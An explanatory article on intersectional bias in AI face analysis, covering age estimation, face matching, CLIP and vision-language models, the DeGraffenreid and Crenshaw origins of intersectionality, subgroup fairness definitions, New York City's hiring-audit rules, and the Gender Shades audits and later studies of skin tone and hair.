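# Intersectional bias in AI judgments of faces: how gender, age and race interact with appearance

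## What do AI systems infer from a photograph of a face?

Software now estimates people's age from a selfie, checks whether two photographs show the same person, ranks pictures by how well they fit a phrase, and answers written questions about strangers. These systems show intersectional bias when their errors or judgments depend on a combination of characteristics, such as being both old and female, in a way that neither characteristic explains alone. For example, a system can do well for women as a whole and for Black people as a whole and still do badly for Black women. Appearance also matters, since a smile or a flattering photograph may help one group more than another.

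Most people will probably first encounter AI face analysis in an age check. CaraComp's *Age Verification* (2026), an article by a vendor of face recognition software, reports that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has named four ways for social media platforms to find users under 16: facial age estimation, document checks, digital ID and bank checks. The article adds that platforms must test everyone to find the under-16s, so adults may face the check too. CaraComp's *iOS Age Verification* (2026) describes a selfie check for iPhone owners who need to prove they are adults; Apple says its servers process the picture and then discard it. The Star's *The Internet is starting to card everyone* (2026) reports that the companies that build such systems are making good money from them.

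Hiring is a more contested use. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) list video interviews and personality matching among the recruitment steps that now use AI. Their early example is HireVue, which advertised its video assessments as giving "excellent insight" into social intelligence and personality traits. The 2026 working paper of the same title refers to growing use of face-derived personality scores in industry screening.

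### Four kinds of system

A classifier takes one photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, or a number. Rekognition, a service sold by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, labels a face "male" or "female" with a level of confidence. According to AWS's *FaceDetail*, it can also return an age range and a flag for whether the person has a beard. The gender label is a guess from physical appearance. AWS warns that it does not capture gender identity, that a male actor in a long wig and earrings might be labelled female, and that nobody should use it for decisions about a person's rights or access to services. The warning applies to much of the research too, because in most studies of face analysis "gender" and "race" are labels in a dataset or categories that onlookers perceived, and gender usually has only two values.

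Face matching compares two photographs, such as a passport picture and a frame from a camera at the gate, and produces a similarity score. According to AWS, Amazon's software compares the largest face in the source image with every face it detects in the target image and returns the matches in descending order of similarity. Someone then has to decide how high a score counts as "the same person". A higher cut-off accepts fewer strangers but rejects more true matches. To reduce false negatives, where the right person gets too low a score, AWS suggests comparing several source images. It also recommends that a human review the result when the decision affects someone's rights.

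CLIP works differently, and it takes a little geometry to see how. It is a vision-language model, meaning a model that relates images to text. Its developers trained it on a very large collection of images and accompanying texts from the internet. It converts any image into a vector, which is simply a long list of numbers, and converts any text into a vector of the same length. One can picture each vector as an arrow. If a picture and a phrase belong together, their arrows should point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how far they do:

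cos(i, t) = (i · t) / (|i| |t|)

Here i is the image vector and t the text vector. The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the product of their lengths leaves only the effect of direction. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. With only two numbers per vector, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give 0.

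Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, used this score to study first impressions. They paired each face with a phrase such as "a photo of a friendly person" and got a single number for the pair. The number means little alone, so they compared it across faces. But even with the neutral phrase "a photo of a person", the faces of Asian women scored significantly higher than those of all other groups, and the faces of Black men significantly lower. Some of any gap on "friendly" would therefore be unrelated to friendliness, so they subtracted each face's neutral score. In an invented example, one face scores 0.24 on the friendly phrase and 0.22 on the neutral one, and a second face scores 0.22 and 0.19. The first face has the higher raw score on "friendly", but after the subtraction the second scores higher, at 0.03 compared with 0.02.

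People usually encounter CLIP through other products. Developers use it to search image collections, sort pictures into categories and guide image generators, so a skewed association in CLIP can carry over into those products.

Other vision-language models are chatbots that accept pictures and answer in text. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) showed such models one face at a time and asked questions such as "Is the person in the picture (a) confident or (b) insecure", which the models answered with a letter. The order of the options can sway a model, so the researchers asked each question in four versions, swapping which word came first and which letter the instructions mentioned first, and averaged the results.

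Gulati and colleagues allowed no neutral answer. One can object that a forced choice shows which way a model leans when it has to pick, not how often it would offer such an opinion in ordinary use. They reply that users of these general-purpose models expect an answer, so any bias will come out whether or not the developers had forced choices in mind. That seems fair for the seven openly available models they tested, but less so for products with safeguards. They report that GPT-4 often declined to respond to a picture of a single face, but they left it out mainly because the owners of the photographs forbid their use with models that run on a company's servers.

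### When "bias" means error and when it means treatment

Some of these outputs have a right answer, such as a person's age or whether two passport photographs show the same traveller. For these outputs, bias means that the system is wrong more often, or by a larger amount, for some groups than for others. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, cites a mean error of 3.08 years from tests by NIST, the American standards institute. The direction of the error also matters. If an estimator makes one group look older and another look younger, an age gate set to 18 can admit 16-year-olds from the first group and shut out 20-year-olds from the second, even if the mean error is the same for both.

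Researchers score gender classification as right or wrong by comparing the system's answer with the label in the dataset. If someone assigned that label by looking at the photograph, the score measures how often the system agrees with that person's judgment.

People judge from faces, quickly and without trying, whether someone is trustworthy or fit for a job. Hausladen and colleagues note that such impressions influence decisions even though they are not always accurate. When a model makes these judgments from a photograph, its mistakes cannot be counted because there is no record to check its answers against, as a date of birth provides for age. Bias therefore has to mean unequal treatment, where two people who differ only in race, or only in age, get different answers.

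Calling an association biased requires a standard of comparison, and the choice of standard is partly a matter of values. Hausladen and colleagues explicitly use equal association as their standard, so they count it as gender bias if "CEO" scores closer to pictures of men than of women, even though most large American firms have male chief executives. Someone who wanted an image search to reflect the current workforce would choose a different standard.

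The best evidence that character can be inferred from a face comes from Guenzel and colleagues. They used AI to analyze photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates and score each person on the "Big Five" personality traits, a standard set in psychology. The scores predicted school rank, pay and career advancement about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can your face predict your salary* describes the explanations the researchers considered for a link between face and personality. Genes and hormones may shape both the skull and the temperament, and other people's responses to a face may reinforce certain traits in its owner.

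This result does not justify using face-based scores in hiring. Race also predicts pay, but few would conclude that race measures ability. If employers favour certain faces, a score taken from faces will predict careers even if it measures nothing about personality. A pattern across 96,000 people is also very weak evidence about any one applicant. Guenzel and colleagues themselves raise statistical discrimination, judging individuals by the averages of their group, as an ethical concern.

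### One applicant, four terms

Suppose a recruiter uploads a photograph of an applicant, an unsmiling Black woman in her sixties, and asks a model whether she looks confident or insecure.

The applicant's gender, age and race are **protected attributes**, characteristics on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. Her expression, hair, skin tone, body shape and attractiveness are **appearance cues**, visible features other than the group label itself. *Lookism* (Gulati, Lepri and Oliver, 2024) uses its title term for preferential treatment based on physical appearance, and describes legal protection against it as inconsistent and limited. In many places, an employer could legally reject the applicant for her looks but not for her age. This matters in practice because of the halo effect, people's tendency to credit good-looking people with unrelated virtues.

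The applicant also belongs to a **subgroup**, older Black women, whose members share a combination of attributes.

An invented example illustrates the last term, **interaction**. Suppose a model answers "confident" for 50% of unsmiling older white men and 70% of smiling ones, but for 50% of unsmiling older Black women and 55% of smiling ones. Smiling adds 20 percentage points for the men and 5 for the women, and this 15-point difference in the effect of smiling is the interaction. If smiling instead added 20 points for everyone, but older Black women started from 40%, the model would still answer "confident" for them 10 points less often than for the men, whether or not they smiled. Smiling would no longer interact with group membership. The two cases need different explanations and perhaps different repairs.

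### A lawsuit and an essay

The idea that combinations deserve separate attention comes from American employment law. Five Black women sued General Motors over its "last hired, first fired" layoffs at a car plant in St. Louis. *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the decision by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, recounts the largely undisputed facts. Before 1970 the plant had employed one Black woman, a janitor. Women worked in the cushion room, where car seats were made, but none was Black. The company then hired 6 Black women for hourly production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In January 1974 a recession cut the workforce from 8,561 to 6,378. The layoffs reached everyone hired after May 24, 1968, including every Black woman in production.

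In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), Judge Wangelin of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled on May 4 that the Black women suing General Motors could bring claims over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both". They lost the sex claim partly because the company had hired women, who were white, before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect. Wangelin found the race claims viable but wanted them joined to a similar case before another judge of the same court. When that judge refused, Wangelin dismissed the claims without prejudice, so the women could file again. He did not find that the hiring of Black men disproved the race claim, although popular accounts often say it did.

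The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit wrote that it did "not subscribe entirely" to his reasoning. It upheld part of his ruling on grounds he had not addressed and reversed the rest.

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw made the case famous and introduced the term intersectionality. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, Crenshaw (1989) objected to the "single-axis framework", which looks for disadvantage along one category at a time. This framework defines sex discrimination by the experience of white women and race discrimination by the experience of Black men, so it protects a Black woman only as far as her experience matches one or the other. Crenshaw argued that the same logic should defeat white men's claims of reverse discrimination, because they could not prove race bias if white women do not suffer it, or sex bias if Black men do not. She had found no court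 that rejected their claims on that ground. She also acknowledged that some courts had accepted claims of discrimination against Black women specifically, as in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980).

Another of her cases, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*, is closer to the problems of testing software. Black women held between 0 and 2.2% of the company's first-level supervisory posts from 1976 to 1979, and white men held at least 70%. The court would not let the plaintiff represent all women, because she had complained of discrimination as a Black woman. That left her with statistics on Black women alone, and there were too few Black women for the statistics to prove anything. Face datasets have the same weakness. The 462 people whose photographs Gulati and colleagues used include only 25 for each pairing of gender and race, and the photographs chosen to vary in age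 show only white people, so no test on that set can show how a model treats the applicant in her sixties.

Computer scientists have adopted the part of Crenshaw's argument that can be tested by comparing error rates across groups. The best-known example is *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of commercial gender classifiers that reported error rates for combinations of gender and skin type. But Crenshaw also wrote that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", and that adding Black women to an existing analytical structure would not be enough, because the structure had been developed without them. Applied to software, her criticism extends to the choice of labels and the decision to have a machine judge a stranger's confidence at all, which a comparison of error rates leaves unexamined.

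## Why can an audit of one attribute at a time miss a disadvantaged group?

The simplest test for bias is a single-attribute audit, which compares groups on one protected attribute at a time, such as men with women and then Black people with white people. Auditors usually compare the adverse rate, the share of a group that receives the unfavourable answer or decision, such as "insecure" or "do not invite". But the adverse rate for women is an average over white women, Black women and every other subgroup of women, and that average can stay the same while the subgroups' rates diverge widely. An intersectional audit compares the subgroups directly.

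### How averages hide a subgroup

Suppose a model screens photographs of equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, with these adverse rates. (The figures in this table and the next two are invented.)

| | White | Black | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Women | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Both genders | 20% | 20% | 20% |

An audit can find that men, women, Black people and white people each get the unfavourable answer 20% of the time, even though Black men and white women get it three times as often as Black women and white men. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example, a classifier that accepts all Black men and all white women but no Black women or white men. It still accepts half of each gender and half of each race.

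Biases that nearly cancel out have been found in hiring, though exact cancellation would be a coincidence. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), by researchers at Stanford, Chapman and Northeastern universities, covers about 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor's software. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the pattern in Dunham (2026), *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. If a model selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, the averages look balanced, and the bias shows only when each position is checked separately. Fortune (2026) reports that more than one in four applications from Black job seekers went to positions where the results would trigger federal scrutiny for discrimination. According to Dunham, about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward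 if the software had advanced the disadvantaged groups at the same rate as the most favoured one. The study did not concern photographs, but averaging across genders can hide bias in the same way as averaging across jobs.

A small subgroup can also disappear without any cancellation, simply because it is small:

| Subgroup | People | Adverse rate | Expected adverse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 5% | 20 |
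| White women | 400 | 7% | 28 |
| Black men | 150 | 7% | 10.5 |
| Black women | 50 | 25% | 12.5 |

Men receive 30.5 adverse answers among 550 people, or 5.5%, and women 40.5 among 450, or 9%, a gap of about 3.5 percentage points. The rate is 6% for white people and 11.5% for Black people, a gap of 5.5 points. Between white men and Black women the gap is 20 points. Black women are only a ninth of the women and a quarter of the Black people, so their 25% rate is diluted in both averages. White women and Black men fare almost as well as white men, and nearly the whole problem falls on the 50 Black women. An auditor who saw only the averages would probably report a modest problem for women and a somewhat larger one for Black people.

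An audit of one attribute can even identify the wrong group as disadvantaged. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) describes an imaginary university, using figures adapted from a medical study of kidney stones. Among applicants of race 1, the university admits 93.1% of gender A and 86.7% of gender B. Among applicants of race 2, it admits 73.0% of gender A and 68.8% of gender B. Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall, at 78.0% against 82.6%. This happens because 263 of the 350 applicants of gender A belong to race 2, which has the lower admission rate, compared with only 80 of the 350 applicants of gender B. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Someone who audited gender alone and then tried to close the overall gap would help gender A, which already has the advantage within each race.

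Appearance cues raise the same difficulty. Suppose a model scores people's competence from 0 to 100, and researchers show it equal numbers of men and women, first without glasses and then with them:

| | Without glasses | With glasses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Men | 50 | 38 | −12 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A researcher who averages over everyone will conclude that glasses make no difference, although they raise women's average score by 12 points and lower men's by 12. The average effect is zero only because the photographs show equal numbers of women and men. With 60% women, it would be 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 12 = +2.4 points, and another team testing the same model on those photographs might report that glasses help slightly.

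### Separate effects and interactions

A high adverse rate in a subgroup does not prove that the combination of attributes has an effect of its own, because separate effects can add up. For example, four subgroups of equal size could have adverse rates of 5% for white men, 10% for white women, 10% for Black men and 15% for Black women. Being a woman adds 5 points for either race, and being Black adds 5 points for either gender. These two effects fully account for the 10-point gap between Black women and white men, which is twice the gap that an audit of gender or race alone would find.

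In the table with 50 Black women, separate effects explain much less. Being a woman adds 2 points among white people, and being Black adds 2 points among men. If these effects simply added up, the rate for Black women would be 5 + 2 + 2 = 9%. It is 25%, and the remaining 16 points are the interaction, which is also the difference between the two gender gaps:

(25 − 7) − (7 − 5) = 16

Removing the gender effect and the race effect one at a time would also remove the extra burden on Black women if the rates were 5, 10, 10 and 15%, but it would leave most of that burden in place in the table with 50 Black women.

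Whether an interaction exists can also depend on the scale used to measure it. Say a cue raises the adverse rate from 2% to 4% in one group and from 20% to 30% in another. The first group's rise is smaller in percentage points (2 against 10) but larger as a ratio, because its rate doubles while the other group's grows by half. Among 1,000 people in each group, the cue produces 20 extra adverse answers in the first and 100 in the second, so someone who cares about the number of people harmed will probably prefer points. Someone who cares about how sharply the cue changes a person's own risk may prefer ratios. Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) warn in *FairLens*, a test of vision-language models that lists its gender, race and age groups separately, that when adverse answers are rare, a small gap in points can mean that one group receives them several times as often as another.

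The comparison also depends on which outcome the ratio uses. The same cue lowers the favourable rate from 98% to 96% in the first group and from 80% to 70% in the second. These are ratios of 0.98 and 0.875, so the second group again has the larger change. A claim that a cue "matters more" for one group is therefore incomplete without the scale and the outcome. The example with glasses is less affected by these choices, because glasses raise the women's scores and lower the men's whether the change is measured in points or as a ratio.

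### Definitions that cover every subgroup

Kearns and colleagues named the problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party. A classifier is gerrymandered if it looks fair on each listed group but treats some combination of them very differently. This can happen unintentionally, and the researchers report that standard machine learning methods produced similar violations on real data.

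Their remedy is to choose a whole family of subgroups in advance and set one limit for all of them. For each subgroup g, let α(g) be its share of the population, and let β(g) be the absolute difference between its rate and the overall rate. The classifier meets the standard, which they call statistical parity subgroup fairness, if

α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ for every subgroup g in the family.

A smaller γ makes the definition stricter. In the first table, β = 0 for men, women, white people and Black people. Each of the four subgroups makes up a quarter of the population and differs from the overall 20% by 10 points, so α × β = 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. These differences violate the definition for any γ below 0.025. A second version of the definition compares false positive rates, and its α counts only group members whose correct label is negative.

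This guarantees that no subgroup in the family differs from the overall rate by more than γ/α. With γ = 0.01, a subgroup that makes up half the population must stay within 2 percentage points of the overall rate, but one that makes up 5% may differ by up to 20. The 50 Black women in the second table are just within that limit. They differ from the overall rate of 7.1% by 17.9 points, which multiplied by their 5% share gives 0.00895. Black people as a whole differ by only 4.4 points, but they make up 20% of the population, which gives 0.0088, so the two disparities are almost equally serious by this measure.

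Kearns and colleagues accept this because no sample can settle the exact rate of a very small group. This lets them prove that, with enough data, sample results will be close to population results for every subgroup in the family at once. Foulds and colleagues answer that minorities are the people an intersectional standard ought to protect. They do not reject the size-weighted definition altogether, but they propose another, differential fairness, that does not depend on group size.

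With a single known population, a model M is ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every pair of subgroups sᵢ and sⱼ,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(M = y | sᵢ) / P(M = y | sⱼ) ≤ e^ε.

In words, no subgroup may receive any outcome more than e^ε times as often as another. If ε is 0, all subgroups have identical rates. The smallest ε that a model satisfies is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between two subgroups' rates for any outcome. In the first table, the largest ratio is 30/10, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.10. In the second, it is 25/5, so ε = ln 5, or about 1.61, and this would be the same whether there were 5 Black women or 5,000.

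Foulds and colleagues based the definition on the American "80% rule", or four-fifths rule. Under this guideline, a group's rate of a favourable outcome is evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of an advantaged group's rate. The matching value of ε is 0.223, the natural logarithm of 1/0.8. But differential fairness applies the limit to every outcome, including adverse ones. If one subgroup has an adverse rate of 2% and another 4%, their favourable rates of 98% and 96% easily pass the 80% rule, but their adverse rates differ by a factor of two, which puts ε at 0.69.

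They prove that if a model is ε-differentially fair for combinations of gender, race and nationality, it is at least as fair for gender alone, for gender with nationality, and for any other selection of these attributes. This is because a group's rate is an average of its subgroups' rates and cannot lie outside their range. In the second table, ε is about 0.48 for gender and 0.65 for race, both well under the 1.61 for the subgroups. But a model that is fair for each attribute alone can still be unfair for their combinations. In the first table, ε is 0 for gender and 0 for race but 1.10 for the subgroups.

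The same formula also guarantees that one subgroup's expected benefit is at most e^ε times another's, whatever non-negative value one assigns to each outcome. And if ε is small, it guarantees that an outsider who learns the outcome, such as a loan approval, can infer little from it about the person's race or gender.

Ignoring subgroup size is a problem because estimates for small subgroups are erratic. If no member of a subgroup received the adverse answer, the ratio would be infinite, so Foulds and colleagues offer a version that adds a small constant to each count. They also acknowledge that equal rates are sometimes the wrong target. If university applicants choose departments with different admission rates, a gap in the overall rates may reflect those choices, so a variant of the definition compares rates within each department.

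Neither definition distinguishes interactions from effects that add up. A model with rates of 5, 10, 10 and 15% can fail both, even though a gender effect and a race effect, added together, fully explain those rates. This may hardly matter to the people who receive the bad decisions, but a researcher who wants to know how the model arrived at them needs to test for an interaction.

### What auditors check in practice

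Most fairness tests for language models still examine one attribute at a time, according to *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers added further attributes to existing written test items without changing the task, for example by turning "female employee" into "older female employee". They gave the resulting 479,066 variants to ten models. On tasks with a right answer, the extra attribute made some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct, so overall accuracy could stay almost the same even though many individual answers had changed. The items were text, so the result does not carry over directly to photographs.

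Methods for repairing bias can also miss disadvantaged subgroups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of the field, cites experiments in which common repair methods often met their targets for single attributes while large violations remained for subgroups.

New York City has stricter rules for hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an independent auditor to check the software for bias, covering at least the categories that employers already have to report to the federal government. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the detailed method. For each category, the auditor divides the selection rate by that of the most selected category to get the impact ratio. The auditor must do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for sex combined with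 race and ethnicity, which makes the audit intersectional for those attributes.

The department's worked example supports using the combined table. Women have an impact ratio of 0.979, and the lowest ratio for any race or ethnicity is 0.84, so all the ratios in both single-attribute tables are above four-fifths. In the combined table, one subgroup, Native American or Alaska Native women, falls below that threshold, at 0.789.

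An auditor could legally leave that ratio out, because the rule allows the exclusion of any category with less than 2% of the data, and these women are 17 of 2,571 applicants, or 0.7%. The auditor would still have to publish their number, their selection rate and a justification, so a reader could work out the ratio. Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023), in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, note that the exclusion is consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection. There is also a statistical case for it, because one person can change a small group's ratio considerably. If the imaginary software had selected 8 of the 17 women instead of 7, their impact ratio would have risen to 0.90. But combining attributes produces smaller categories, so the rule will tend to exclude the groups that an intersectional audit is meant to examine.

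The required audit does not cover age or appearance. If software had scored the applicant from the previous section, the unsmiling Black woman in her sixties, the audit would count her only as a Black woman. It would not have to compare older women with younger ones, or check whether a neutral expression lowers some applicants' scores more than others'.

The department's guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), leaves further gaps. An audit may pool data from several employers, even if they used the tool to fill different types of position. That permits the averaging that Bana and her colleagues found misleading. Under American employment law, as Dunham points out, adverse impact is instead assessed one position at a time. The guidance also forbids auditors to guess applicants' demographics with software. This keeps errors by a race or gender classifier out of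 the audit, but it leaves applicants who did not state their race or sex in an "unknown" category. And this law does not require employers to stop using a tool that does badly, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Enforcement has also been weak. The New York State Comptroller judged it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which mentions poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of employers' compliance.

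### Where should the splitting stop?

One objection to intersectional audits is that each added attribute multiplies the number of subgroups. In the General Motors case, Judge Wangelin similarly feared that courts would have to recognise a new protected class for every combination of the old ones. New York's two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories make 14 subgroups. Adding three age bands makes 42, and adding two yes-or-no cues, such as smiling and wearing glasses, makes 168. With 1,000 applicants, that leaves about six people per subgroup on average.

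Kearns and colleagues make a stronger version of the objection, which is that any classifier that makes mistakes is "unfair" to the group of everyone it got wrong. Anyone who can define groups after seeing the results can always find a disadvantaged one, so demanding fairness to every conceivable group makes no sense.

They respond by fixing the family of subgroups beforehand and admitting only those that a reasonably simple rule can describe, such as "Black and female and over 60". The people a model happened to get wrong will rarely fit such a rule. The amount of data required then grows roughly with the number of attributes, even though the number of subgroups doubles with each new one. However, this applies to the size-weighted measure and does not make the selection rate of 17 women any more precise.

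Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is essentially as hard as predicting the model's decisions from protected attributes alone, which is a standard learning problem. If a simple rule such as "Black and female" predicts the decisions better than one could without knowing those attributes, the model treats the people who fit that rule differently. In the worst case, no fast method is certain to find such a rule, but ordinary learning methods often do in practice. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression on a dataset about crime in American communities to check and roughly equalise false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups built from 18 protected attributes.

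Foulds and colleagues shorten the list in another way. Their guarantee holds for larger groups whenever it holds for the subgroups within them, so an auditor needs to check only the finest combinations of attributes. Ten attributes with two values each produce 1,024 of these combinations, compared with 59,048 groups when broader groupings are included. That is still a lot to check, and many of the 1,024 subgroups will be nearly empty in any real dataset.

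The objection does limit what an audit can cover, but an audit can still go well beyond one attribute. An auditor who already has everyone's sex and race can produce New York's 14-row table with almost no extra work. Beyond that, someone has to choose which combinations to test, and the law, the history of discrimination against a group and earlier test results are all better guides than a search through every possible combination. Researchers who test models on photographs have an advantage over employers because they can decide whom to put in the sample. To learn how a model treats older Black women, they can collect or generate as many pictures of them as of young white men.

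## Which people do face classification and matching get wrong most often?

Darker-skinned or Black women had the highest error rate in every gender classifier that the main audits tested. Women from similar backgrounds also fare badly in face matching and age estimation, although much of the evidence there groups people by country of birth. The cause is less settled, and researchers at IBM and Amazon have disputed that skin tone causes the errors.

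### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden because IJB-A, an American government benchmark, included only 22 darker-skinned women among its 500 people (4.4%). A dermatologist placed each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the lightest skin, to type VI, the darkest. Buolamwini and Gebru counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, and inferred gender from names, titles such as Mr or Ms, and appearance.

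In April and May 2017 the three systems had these error rates:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the sample but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the errors. A company that published only the bottom row could still claim that its software was right about nine times in ten.

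Adding separate effects of gender and skin type does not reproduce these rates. With Microsoft's software, the gap in error rates between women and men is 14.8 percentage points among darker-skinned people and 1.7 among lighter-skinned people, so the interaction is 13.1 points. The same subtraction gives 28.6 points for Face++ and 15.9 for IBM. IBM's result reverses when the rates are compared as ratios, because its error rate for women is about 24 times that for men among lighter-skinned people and only about 3 times among darker-skinned people. The first ratio depends on roughly one misclassified man out of 385, so percentage points are the safer scale here.

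Picture quality might have explained the gap, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits had a resolution comparable to the European ones and whose parliament had both lighter- and darker-skinned members. The error rates for darker-skinned women were similar there, at 23.8% for Microsoft, 36.0% for Face++ and 33.1% for IBM. Microsoft's software made no mistakes on any other South African subgroup. Only about 27 of the South African members were lighter-skinned women, so the perfect score for them is weak evidence, but the check makes it unlikely that blurry pictures caused the whole gap.

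In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions by then, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best and worst subgroups shrank from 20.8 to 1.5 points at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, but only from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's software misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and software from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified 22.5%, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

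The contrast suggests, but doesn't prove, that publicly naming companies makes them fix their products. Nobody had run the same test on Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved as well. The three companies in the first audit could also have tuned their software to its benchmark, which the audit described in enough detail for others to rebuild.

IBM rebuilt its software and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, where Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. Most of the difference is probably because IBM counted only answers given with more than 99% confidence, while the auditors counted every answer. In the first audit, IBM's software was least confident about darker-skinned women, so IBM's method excludes many of the hardest cases from the group with the most errors.

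### Skin tone, hair or something else?

Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that darker skin alone might not cause the errors. Darker skin might be correlated with facial proportions or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the companies' training photographs.

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) at IBM tested the company's own classifier in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. They assembled a close copy of the parliamentary benchmark with 1,204 portraits and found the same pattern. The classifier was right for 82.5% of darker-skinned women and at least 98.5% of every other subgroup. They then lightened or darkened the skin in the portraits without changing the shape of the face. They could do this because image software can separate brightness from colour, and brightness accounted for nearly all the difference between light and dark skin in these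 portraits.

The classifier scores each face from 0 to 1 and classifies it as male if the score is above 0.5. The researchers lightened the skin in photos of darker-skinned women, first with a simple brightness shift and then with a slower method that produced more natural pictures. The score moved by no more than 0.1 for 87% of the women with the first method and 77% with the second. Darkening the skin of lighter-skinned women had even less effect, and at most 2 of the 296 became misclassified. The researchers concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect.

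That seems slightly too strong, because skin tone may have changed the result in some close cases, though it was not the main cause of the errors. By the team's count, the classifier misclassified 33 of the 212 darker-skinned women. Lightening corrected 5 of these errors (15%) with the first method and 9 (27%) with the second.

Hair length looked like a more promising explanation, because 29 of those 33 women had short hair. The classifier was right for 75% of darker-skinned women with short hair and 92% of those with long hair. For lighter-skinned women, the figures were 90% and 99.5%. Short hair was also more common among the darker-skinned women in the sample (72%) than among the lighter-skinned women (46%), which widens the overall gap. But hair length cannot explain the whole gap, because accuracy was still lower for darker-skinned women by 15 points among women with short hair and by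 7.5 points among women with long hair.

Muthukumar and colleagues next cropped the portraits to leave out the hair. IBM's commercial service could not work from faces cropped this tightly, so they built other classifiers for this test. One got 66.3% of darker-skinned women right, compared with 80.6% of lighter-skinned women, and a second, more accurate one had a gap at least as large. They concluded that hair did not drive the gap either. The result shows that a gap can arise without any information about hair, but IBM's classifier may still have used hair.

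Finally, they looked for the smallest part of each picture that would lead their own classifier to the same answer. For women this was mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, and for men the nose and forehead. The women's lips often looked pink or red. They attribute this to the classifier's training on photographs of celebrities, who wear more make-up than most people and were mostly of European descent.

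Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, used computer-generated faces to vary skin tone, hair length and gender separately. Several of them worked at Amazon, but they tested two research classifiers of their own so that others could repeat the work. On real portraits of parliamentarians, both classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On 5,335 generated adult faces, skin tone made no consistent difference. Short hair raised the error rate for women but hardly affected it for men. Beards, make-up and age also affected errors.

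The two teams therefore agree about skin tone but seem to disagree about hair, perhaps partly because they defined "short" differently. Muthukumar and colleagues counted 46% of the lighter-skinned women in parliament as short-haired, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues found hardly any in almost the same portraits. If one team counted only cropped hair as short and the other counted anything above the shoulders, each team's finding could be right under its own definition.

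The image generator that Balakrishnan and colleagues used tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. A classifier could use the earrings as a clue to gender, which would make it look more accurate on dark-skinned women, the subgroup in dispute. The researchers noticed this only after collecting their data.

A generated face also has no gender except the one onlookers see in it, so the team treated onlookers' answers as correct and discarded faces that drew unclear ones. When software mistakes a real woman for a man, that counts as an error even if strangers often make the same mistake. A generated face that looked like hers would be labeled a man or dropped from the test, so the error would go uncounted. If strangers make this mistake more often about darker-skinned women, a test on generated faces will understate how often software gets their gender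 wrong.

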